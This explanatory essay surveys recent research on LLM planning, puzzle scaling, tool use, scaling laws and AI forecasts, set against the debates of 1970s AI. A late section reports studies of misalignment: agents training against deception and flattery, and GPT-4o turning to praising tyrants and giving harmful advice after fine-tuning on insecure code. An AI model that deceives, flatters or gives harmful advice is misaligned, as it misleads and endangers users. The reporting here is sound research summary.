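In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model, the same 40 small blocks problems with none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the names replaced by meaningless ones. It solved 67.5, 62.5, 47.5, 37.5 and 40 percent, respectively. With only 40 problems, the difference between the last two scores is probably chance, but the overall fall is clearer. The shortest solutions were the same throughout, so the names alone caused the decline. The model always attempted a plan, and the extra failures as more names were replaced came from badly formed actions and actions that were impossible at that point.

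### Frontier models against planning programs

PlanBench's blocks problems have at most five blocks and never need more than 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses much harder problems, with 45 new ones in each of eight domains from the 2023 international planning competition. The blocks problems have up to 477 blocks, and some plans have more than a thousand steps. Each language model had one attempt at each problem and could not run code. The conventional planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes per problem. Any valid plan counted, however long. A 2026 update added newer models to the comparison.

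| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These results overturn the earlier conclusion that language models cannot plan. Replacing every name with a random string still lowers scores, but much less for the best model. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer problems after the change, while DeepSeek-R1 solved two fifths fewer.

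Recognizing a domain does not appear to have helped Gemini cope with the change of names. Its written reasoning often identified the blocks world and three other domains from their structure alone, so it might have recalled solutions to those problems. It never identified the other four domains. If recognition had helped, Gemini should have lost fewer problems in the domains it recognized, but it lost seven in each group, going from 104 to 97 solved in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. Eight domains are too few to rule out any help from memory.

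In the blocks world, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 problems, compared with 29 for Scorpion Maidu. Gemini often used the recipe of unstacking and rebuilding. The prompt did not include this recipe, but it appears in plenty of published text. The model was therefore using knowledge to avoid the combinatorial explosion, as Michie and Minsky had recommended. It was still less reliable than a short program that follows the recipe, which would have solved all 45 problems.

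The models did worse on problems with less repetition. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a maze and can easily trap one in a corner, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. The planners also solved all 45 elevator problems, nine more than Gemini. The planners ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory, often for only a few seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Corrêa and colleagues add that conventional planners are still far ahead at finding the shortest plan, which is NP-hard in the blocks world.

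Finding some valid plan from a complete list of rules is therefore solved within limits, though the problems are still microworlds. The best language models do about as well as the best general planners of 2023, but they cost much more to run and still fail on about a third of large problems.

### Puzzles that grow

*The Illusion of Thinking* attracted wide attention in June 2025 because it reported that reasoning models suddenly began to fail as puzzles grew larger. The Apple researchers tested several models on four kinds of puzzle that they could enlarge piece by piece. They analyzed 25 attempts at each size and allowed models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens. Beyond a certain size, around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed almost every time. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Giving them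 the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi or for a puzzle with jumping checkers made little difference.

This resembles what happened to the early search programs, but combinatorial explosion cannot be the cause in the Tower of Hanoi. In the shortest solution, every other move shifts the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction and returning to the first peg after the last. Each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk in place. Someone who knows this rule never has to choose between moves. The difficulty is the length of the answer, which grows from 31 moves for five disks to 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

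A longer answer gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model solving the Tower of Hanoi gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, and one mistake ruins the solution. Its chance of success is 0.999 raised to the power of the number of moves, which is 97 percent for five disks, 77 percent for eight, 36 percent for ten and 2 percent for twelve. On a graph of success rate against number of disks, performance appears to collapse, although the model's accuracy on each move stays the same.

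*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models to write the opening moves of a ten-disk solution and varying the number of moves. The researchers labeled the disks in random order so that the models could not copy a memorized answer. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the decline fitted a formula in which small random errors accumulate. The paper concludes that the models' reasoning had not broken down.

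A constant error rate does not fully explain Apple's results, though. In the eight-disk puzzle, the first mistake usually came around move 40 or 50. A model that averaged one mistake every 50 moves would solve the five-disk puzzle only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. It also sometimes failed earlier with twelve disks than with ten. The chance of a mistake on each move must therefore be higher in larger puzzles, which also require more moves.

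Lawsen (2025) replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the language model Claude Opus. Lawsen estimated that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so a thirteen-disk solution would not fit within the 64,000-token limit. Some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long. The limit explains failures on the largest puzzles but not those at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that the models had chosen to stop early. In a revised version, the Apple researchers removed puzzles with more than twelve disks and pointed out that the first wrong move usually came long before the end.

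Lawsen had a stronger objection about another puzzle, river crossing, which is similar to the missionaries and cannibals problem that the General Problem Solver could handle. Actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the original study had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable cases. The Apple researchers dropped these cases and noted that the models had mostly begun to fail at three pairs, which takes only eleven crossings.

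*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version ten times and using only river crossings that have a solution. The model reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With four places, one pair can act as the crew, taking one other pair across on each trip and coming back for the next. A hundred pairs need 197 crossings, but these only repeat the same steps. With three places this method does not work and very few sequences succeed, so the difficulty came from tight constraints rather than size, as with satisfiability.

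In the Tower of Hanoi test, Gemini had to give only a few moves at a time, starting from the position it had reached. It still began to struggle at around eight disks, so a limit on the length of one answer did not fully explain the difficulty. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

Accumulating errors are easier to overcome than combinatorial explosion, because a system can check its work as it goes. Later in 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the twenty-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They gave a language model the rule, asked it for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among several independent answers. If wrong answers are rare and seldom agree, voting makes the error rate tiny with modest extra computation. Error correction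 of this kind would not help a search with 30 choices at every step, because even perfect accuracy would leave too many lines to examine.

Systems that check each step can therefore solve long puzzles with a known rule, but a model that has to write out the answer in one go can solve them only within limits. Apple's blocks-world results are harder to judge. Lawsen noticed that the prompt asked for the minimum number of moves, although the researchers accepted any valid solution. The models may have been trying to find the shortest solution, which is NP-hard, when finding any valid solution is easy.

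### Keeping track of what changes

A model can make a wrong move in one of these puzzles because it chose badly, or because it chose sensibly for a position that is no longer the current one. *LEAD* (2026) distinguishes these errors by giving the model the best strategy and having it write the new position after every move. Writing the new position is close to the original frame problem, because the model has to update the disk that moved and leave the others where they were.

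Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster tested this more directly in 2023. They described what several boxes contained and a series of changes, such as moving a book from one box to another, then asked what each box contained at the end. Of the models they tried, only those in the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI had trained on a lot of computer code, could do the task. The weaker models tended to repeat a box's original contents even after they had changed. McCarthy and Hayes's axioms had the opposite fault, because they could not establish that anything stayed the same.

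Long plans give indirect evidence about how well newer models keep track of a changing situation, because each action in a valid plan must be possible after the actions before it. Corrêa and colleagues found several valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one by GPT-5 with 1,729 steps for an elevator. But an elevator plan can follow a simple routine of collecting passengers and dropping them off one after another, which requires little tracking. Sokoban is a better test because each push can block a later one, and the models did worse on it.

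In all these tasks, the rules also specify exactly what each action changes. None requires a model to infer, for example, that moving a cup also moves the spoon in it. Models can track stated changes, though they make errors in long puzzles. Tests with complete rules cannot show whether models notice unstated side effects, and they do not address Dennett's wider problem of relevance.

### What tools change

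Most of these experiments did not let the model run programs. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) compared the same models with and without this ability. Their task is related to the parity problem that the perceptron could not solve. A hidden formula consists of many terms, each of which depends on three of twelve binary digits. Each example's label depends on whether the number of active terms that are true is odd or even. The model gets the terms found so far and 32 examples, and must find the next term.

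This takes hardly any search, because there are only 220 ways to choose three digits from twelve. Most of the work is calculating the known terms for each example and cancelling their effect. There are 127 known terms, and about half are active in a typical example, so this takes around 2,000 small calculations, and a few mistakes can spoil the result.

With 15 known terms and no tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got all ten problems right and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got six. With 127 known terms, each got 3 out of 100. When they could write and run code, GPT-5.6 Sol got 50 out of 50 and Claude Opus 4.8 got 49 out of 50. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the point of failure has probably moved, but the contrast is too large to be chance.

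Koplow and colleagues also tested whether writing a program helps by itself. They let two smaller Qwen models solve one step with code. They then left the working program in view but stopped the models from running it on the next step. Both models fell to about the level of guessing, even with three chances to revise their answers. The improvement therefore came from having a computer carry out the steps exactly.

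Lawsen had found something similar in a few trials with the Tower of Hanoi. Several models wrote a short, correct program for the fifteen-disk puzzle, whose solution has 32,767 moves. The Apple researchers objected that such a test would show nothing about reasoning, because standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They compared letting a model write a program to letting a student use software in an exam on integration.

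The objection is reasonable if the aim is to measure what a model can do unaided. It matters less for the complaint that AI could not extend its domains, because nobody in the 1970s objected to programs using a computer's arithmetic. People then had to supply the procedure for each new domain. A model that writes and runs a suitable procedure does part of that work itself, though copying a famous program is much weaker evidence of this than writing one for an unfamiliar problem.

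Tools do not make every large problem manageable. Finding the shortest plan for rearranging blocks is NP-hard, so a program that a language model writes to do it can run out of time on a few hundred blocks, just as a person's program can.

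## Present arguments about scaling

In 1976 Moravec could only argue that bigger machines would help. Companies have since tried bigger machines, and corporate investment in AI passed $252 billion in 2024, according to Stanford figures that Senator cites. The results changed the argument over scaling resources but did not end it. Several current positions closely resemble ones from the 1970s, and people who accept the same results disagree about what AI still lacks.

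### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) makes the best-known case for scaling. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards), argues that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject, "and by a large margin". His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, he writes, researchers built in what they knew, which helped only for a while, and then a more general method that used far more computing power overtook theirs.

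Sutton argues that researchers make the mistake because computers hardly get faster during one research project, so adding knowledge is the quickest way to improve a program. Over a longer period computing becomes far cheaper, but by then the added knowledge has often made the program too complicated to take advantage of the extra computing power.

This reverses Minsky and Papert's preference for KNOWLEDGE over POWER, but Sutton's choice differs from theirs because the POWER strategy left out learning. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that can use unlimited computing power, and learning can supply the knowledge that Minsky and Papert wanted without anyone writing it down. Sutton agrees with Dreyfus on one point when he calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wants researchers to stop looking for simple ways to describe them.

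Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*, replied to Sutton within a week that human ingenuity had moved into designing the networks and labeling the pictures that trained them. People also supplied convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, so that a network does not have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Brooks wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including this human work and the electricity. Sutton's essay mentions that modern vision systems still build in convolution, so the two men differ mainly over how much such help matters.

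Samuel Albanie, who now works on evaluating AI models, spent months designing specialized networks as a computer vision researcher at Oxford. In early 2021, a simple system with far more training beat them. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) calls the belief he formed from this the "Compute Theory of Everything" and traces it to Moravec's 1976 essay. He relies most on Moravec's later observation that AI improves about as fast as researchers get better hardware. Albanie does not try to separate the effect of hardware from that of new methods, which Moravec had been unable to do.

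New Savanna's blog post *The compute theory of everything* (2026) reprinted part of the essay the following month and replied that computing power is necessary but not sufficient, because language models have a limited design. McCarthy had given Moravec almost the same answer.

### What a scaling law predicts

Supporters of scaling now have a measured relation between resources and results, which Moravec lacked. It concerns a model's loss, its average error in predicting text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one quarter gives 1.39. The model's loss is the average of these values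 over a large text.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that loss fell along smooth curves, some of them spanning more than seven factors of ten. For models whose size suited the available computing power, C, the curve was

L(C) ∝ C<sup>−0.05</sup>

Ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11 percent (a factor of 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89), and a thousand times cuts it by 29 percent. Halving the loss takes 2<sup>20</sup> times the computing power, roughly the millionfold increase that Moravec asked for.

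Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected Kaplan's advice on how to divide computing power between a larger model and more text. They fitted a formula in which N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens of training text:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/D<sup>0.28</sup>

The 1.69 remains however large the model and its training data, because no model can predict every word. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula predicts a loss of 1.99. Hoffmann's team used about the same computing power to train Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion weights but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula predicts a loss of 1.94. The difference in loss is small, but Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60 percent for Gopher. Later researchers refitted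 the data and got noticeably different constants, so the formula is a rough guide outside the range that Hoffmann's team measured.

Scaling laws describe diminishing returns, as in chess, where a computer a thousand times faster can search only about two steps further ahead. Scaling still looks attractive because small reductions in loss have often come with large gains in ability, but the formulas do not predict which abilities will appear or when.

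OpenAI's own figures show how loosely loss and capability can be connected. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which developers apply after a model has learned to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still considers loss a good way to forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training, but loss does not measure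 the gains from the second.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, the probability that a model gives to the correct next token rises by about 17 percent a year on average, compared with 2 percent before. This is good evidence against the view that the first stage of training had stopped improving. It is weaker evidence for a scaling law because, as Raschka notes, OpenAI plotted loss against the date rather than computing power. Better data or methods could have caused some of the fall. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects a measurement error, and the sample of code was small.

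### Doubts that scaling is enough

Most researchers surveyed by AAAI (2025), the field's main scientific society, did not expect scaling alone to succeed. TechSpot reports that 76 percent of 475 respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding computing power and data to current models would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across nearly all mental tasks. As in the 1972 poll that Michie reported, the field as a whole was more cautious than its most prominent optimists. But 67 percent of the respondents were academics, according to The Decoder, and they answered before the mathematical proofs of 2026. The question was also about scaling up existing approaches, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI soon from scaling combined with one or two new ideas.

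Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, took roughly this position in a November 2025 interview. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and thought the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. He did not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, because models generalize much worse than people. He compared the models to a student who practices competitive programming for ten thousand hours and wins contests. Another student practices for a hundred hours and does nearly as well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career.

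François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, used a similar idea to define intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He chose this measure because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce skill at almost any one task, a problem Minsky and Papert had seen in Evans's program for shape puzzles. Chollet's puzzles show a few colored grids changed according to a hidden rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5 percent in 2024, despite far more training. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 76 percent, or 88 percent with 172 times the computing power. Chollet accepted this as a real advance in adapting to new tasks. The result supports his claim that training larger models on more text was not enough, but it also supports Sutton's argument, since the new method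 succeeded by using more computing power in a different way.

Sutton himself doubts that language models are the right method. In a September 2025 interview he said that they learn what a person would write, whereas an intelligent agent should learn what will happen when it acts. He argued that they have no goal in the world and get no feedback from it. He also thought that they depend on the human knowledge in their training text, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson. Developers have partly met the objection about feedback by training models on whether their programs run and their answers are right. However, a model's weights usually stay fixed once it is in use.

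The psychologist Gary Marcus, Lenat's co-author, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training examples and need explicit symbols and rules. In July 2025 he pointed out that o3 did much better on some problems when it could write and run code, and he took this as support for combining neural networks with symbolic methods. The experiments with hidden formulas in the last section also support this combination. But McCarthy and Lenat expected people to write the symbolic part, whereas now a neural network writes the program for each problem, so the evidence supports little of their older plan for building such systems.

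### Two forecasts from November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had long emphasized what models could not learn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains why he changed his mind. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

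Patel's main reason is progress in mathematics, where models went from struggling with school competitions to solving a famous open problem in about two years. He thinks AI research will follow because an idea for training a model, like a proof, can be tested. He also cites METR, an independent evaluation group, which found that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI.

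In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They differ mostly over whether AI researchers could keep making large advances with a fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that they could.

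Senator lists three ways a boom can end: in disillusionment, as with the expert systems of the 1980s, in a gradual return to realism, or in an "explosion" that transforms the world. Patel now expects the explosion. Simon made a similar forecast in 1957, also after some impressive results in mathematics, but he based it on a few small programs. Patel's forecast is much better supported for proofs because it draws on hundreds of new theorems. Comparisons with the 1970s are most useful for judging the step from proofs to everything else.

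### Longer tasks and the combinatorial explosion

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who left Meta to build a different kind of AI, makes an argument about long answers that resembles Lighthill's argument about search. He expects a model's chance of finishing a task to fall exponentially with the number of steps because small errors accumulate, as in the Tower of Hanoi tests.

This decline is much easier to overcome than the explosion in search. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Searching ten steps further in chess, with 30 choices at each step, takes about 600 trillion times as much work. LeCun's argument also assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but a model can run a program it has written, see that the program fails, and fix it.

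Measurements have contradicted his pessimism. METR estimates how long a software task can be, measured by the time a human would need, for a model to complete it half the time. Albanie gives about five minutes for the best model of early 2024 and 4 hours 49 minutes for the best of late 2025, with a wide margin of error. If failures occur at a constant rate during a task, that rate fell almost sixtyfold in under two years. By 2026 an OpenAI system could work for 88 hours and solve the Navier-Stokes problem.

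In training, the time needed for each piece of feedback still rises in proportion to the length of the task. A task that takes 88 hours and ends in a single verdict gives the model one piece of feedback, while one-minute tasks would give more than five thousand in the same time. A more serious problem is that a model that never succeeds has no successes to learn from. If a task needs twenty right decisions, a model that gets each right half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts, while one that gets each right 90 percent of the time succeeds about once in eight. The combinatorial explosion is therefore still present in training, but the knowledge a model gets from reading text keeps it under control. Michie had expected the right knowledge to do this, though he did not expect it to come from predicting words.

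### Microworlds and tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so developers train models heavily on mathematics and programming. They choose these subjects partly for their tidiness, as earlier researchers chose the blocks world. Patel quotes Toby Ord, who writes that AI is starting to automate proof but has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel answers that AI companies mostly want to know whether an idea makes a model better, which they can measure.

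He accepts that much ordinary work is different. Patel wrote in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem but cannot edit his videos. According to Senator, expert systems had a related limitation. Some could diagnose illnesses well but saved doctors little work, because diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job.

Whether this training resembles a microworld depends on what carries over to other subjects. Patel's best examples are of methods that carried over. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind current language models, for translation, and it also worked well for images and much else. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming before using them widely. But a method can extend to new domains even when the skill it produces does not. AlphaZero's method worked in three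 games, although a network trained on chess could not play Go.

In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues tested whether narrow training carries over to other subjects by training an open model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics. The model also improved on other subjects when it was trained with reinforcement learning. When it was trained to imitate worked solutions instead, its gains in mathematics carried over poorly and it got worse at some other tasks. The result comes mainly from one model, but it shows that narrow training can carry over and that how well it does so depends on the training method.

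Efforts to make models behave as their developers intend give more mixed evidence. Jack Lindsey, who leads work at Anthropic on how models function internally, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had more success. They let AI agents devise training against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the faults on a test that the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large.

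These findings are compatible because Chen's team looked for the same fault in new tests, while Lindsey is concerned with character across very different situations. Too much can also carry over from training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise tyrants and give harmful advice in conversations unrelated to programming. What SHRDLU learned about steeples applied only in the blocks world, but what a language model learns can spread widely, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict where.

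### Common sense and physical knowledge

Arguments about what programs lack have moved from facts to physical skill. LeCun calculates that a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours has taken in about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes through the optic nerves, at around two million bytes a second. A large language model is trained on a similar amount of text, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read. He concludes that text provides too little information, and wants systems that learn to predict how physical situations change.

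LeCun's calculation is no better a guide to common sense than Minsky's estimates of how many facts a person knows. Most of what reaches the eye is repetitive, as Rothschild's comparison of a sentence with a video suggests, and people who are blind from birth acquire common sense without visual input. LeCun is more persuasive about skills such as folding a shirt or pouring from a full jug, which people rarely describe in enough detail for others to copy. Dreyfus thought all common sense was like this, but language models have learned a large part of it from text, so his view now holds only for the part that involves bodies.

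Erdil expects AI to master that part too, and predicts that by the end of 2027 it will control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Since he is the more cautious forecaster, this suggests that many people on both sides now expect AI to acquire physical skill eventually. But folding laundry is one task in a fairly orderly setting, and Brooks's objection to Shakey's evenly lit rooms would still apply until the same robot could cope with an unfamiliar house.

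### Relevance in long tasks

Language models avoid the failure of Dennett's robots by using all the earlier words of a text at once. But a typical transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so ten times as much text needs a hundred times as many comparisons. Like the growth in the number of frame axioms, this is a burden but not a combinatorial explosion.

Finding the right fact in a long text is a separate problem. In 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid a sentence in documents of different lengths, such as one stating that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and asked models which character had been to Dresden. The question and the sentence share no useful words, so a model has to connect them using the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o was right 99 percent of the time in short documents and 70 percent at 32,000 tokens. Those scores are out of date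 because the model is old, but the test separates relevance from knowledge better than Dennett's story did. GPT-4o could make the connection in short documents, so missing knowledge doesn't explain its lower score in long ones.

Work that lasts for weeks makes this harder, because much of the relevant information was never in one document. Sutskever described a model that introduced a second bug while fixing the first, then brought back the first while fixing the second. The model had access to the code but did not keep track of what its own change affected. Patel, even after changing his mind, thinks that models' weak learning makes them less productive. An employee gradually learns which customers complain and which rules nobody follows, but a model with fixed weights has to get such information from notes, and someone, or the model itself, has to judge in advance what will be worth writing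 down. Fodor's puzzle remains as a practical problem of errors whose frequency developers can measure and reduce.

### Chips, energy and data

The hardware problem has changed most. In the 1970s AI researchers worked on machines about a hundredth as fast as the largest available, whereas today they use many of the largest. In the 1980s small companies made specialized AI machines, mostly for research laboratories, and Senator recounts how cheaper general-purpose workstations overtook these machines. Today's AI chips are less likely to be overtaken in the same way because their makers are among the richest companies in the world.

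The limits on scaling are now physical and financial. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that power and chip supplies would allow a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations by 2030, ten thousand times as many as GPT-4 used. With Kaplan's exponent, that increase would cut the loss by 37 percent. Another ten-thousandfold increase would be far harder to achieve.

Training data could run short first. In Hoffmann's formula, a model of unlimited size trained on D tokens still has a loss of 1.69 + 410.7/D<sup>0.28</sup>, and only more text can reduce the second term. Using a hundred times the computing power calls for roughly ten times the text. Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, some twenty times what large models were trained on in 2024.

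Better text can partly replace more text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the best public training data and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 in small test runs. Newer data cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. They warn that the comparison undervalues design, whose main contribution was to make very large training runs possible. Careful selection of training data may also matter less for large models. They did not test whether text written by AI can make up for a shortage of human text, which could decide how long the first stage of training keeps improving.

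These limits are central to the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Moravec had wanted faster machines partly so that researchers could test more ideas. Automated researchers would have ideas much faster than people, but they would still need chips for their experiments. Erdil's longer estimate is reasonable if most progress comes from large experiments, while Kokotajlo's is easier to defend if small experiments are a good guide to large ones.

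### Curves and general-purpose models

Scaling laws let a laboratory use small models to predict how a large one will perform before paying to train it. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Nobody in 1973 could do anything similar. Green had results for three discs but could only offer an opinion about four, and Lighthill had to judge the prospects of a whole field from examples. The closest equivalent came from chess. Around 1980 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had versions of his program Belle play each other at different search depths, and found that each extra step was worth roughly 200 rating points. This gave good reason to expect stronger chess machines, but not progress in other domains.

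The other major difference is that each program of the 1970s had only one domain. DENDRAL's success with molecules did not help anyone write a program that understood stories, so Lighthill could reasonably treat AI as a collection of separate efforts. Pachocki writes that the many methods in use today mostly draw on the intelligence of one general predictor, trained on a very large body of text. A model can prove a theorem and then answer a question about a birthday party without a programmer adding anything, so the complaint that AI could not extend its domains no longer holds in the form that Lighthill and Dreyfus gave it.

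This generality also makes a language model's scaling curve harder to interpret than Thompson's. Belle only played chess, and its rating measured how well it played. A language model's loss is an average over all the text in a sample, so it can fall steadily while the model remains poor at a task that rarely appears there.
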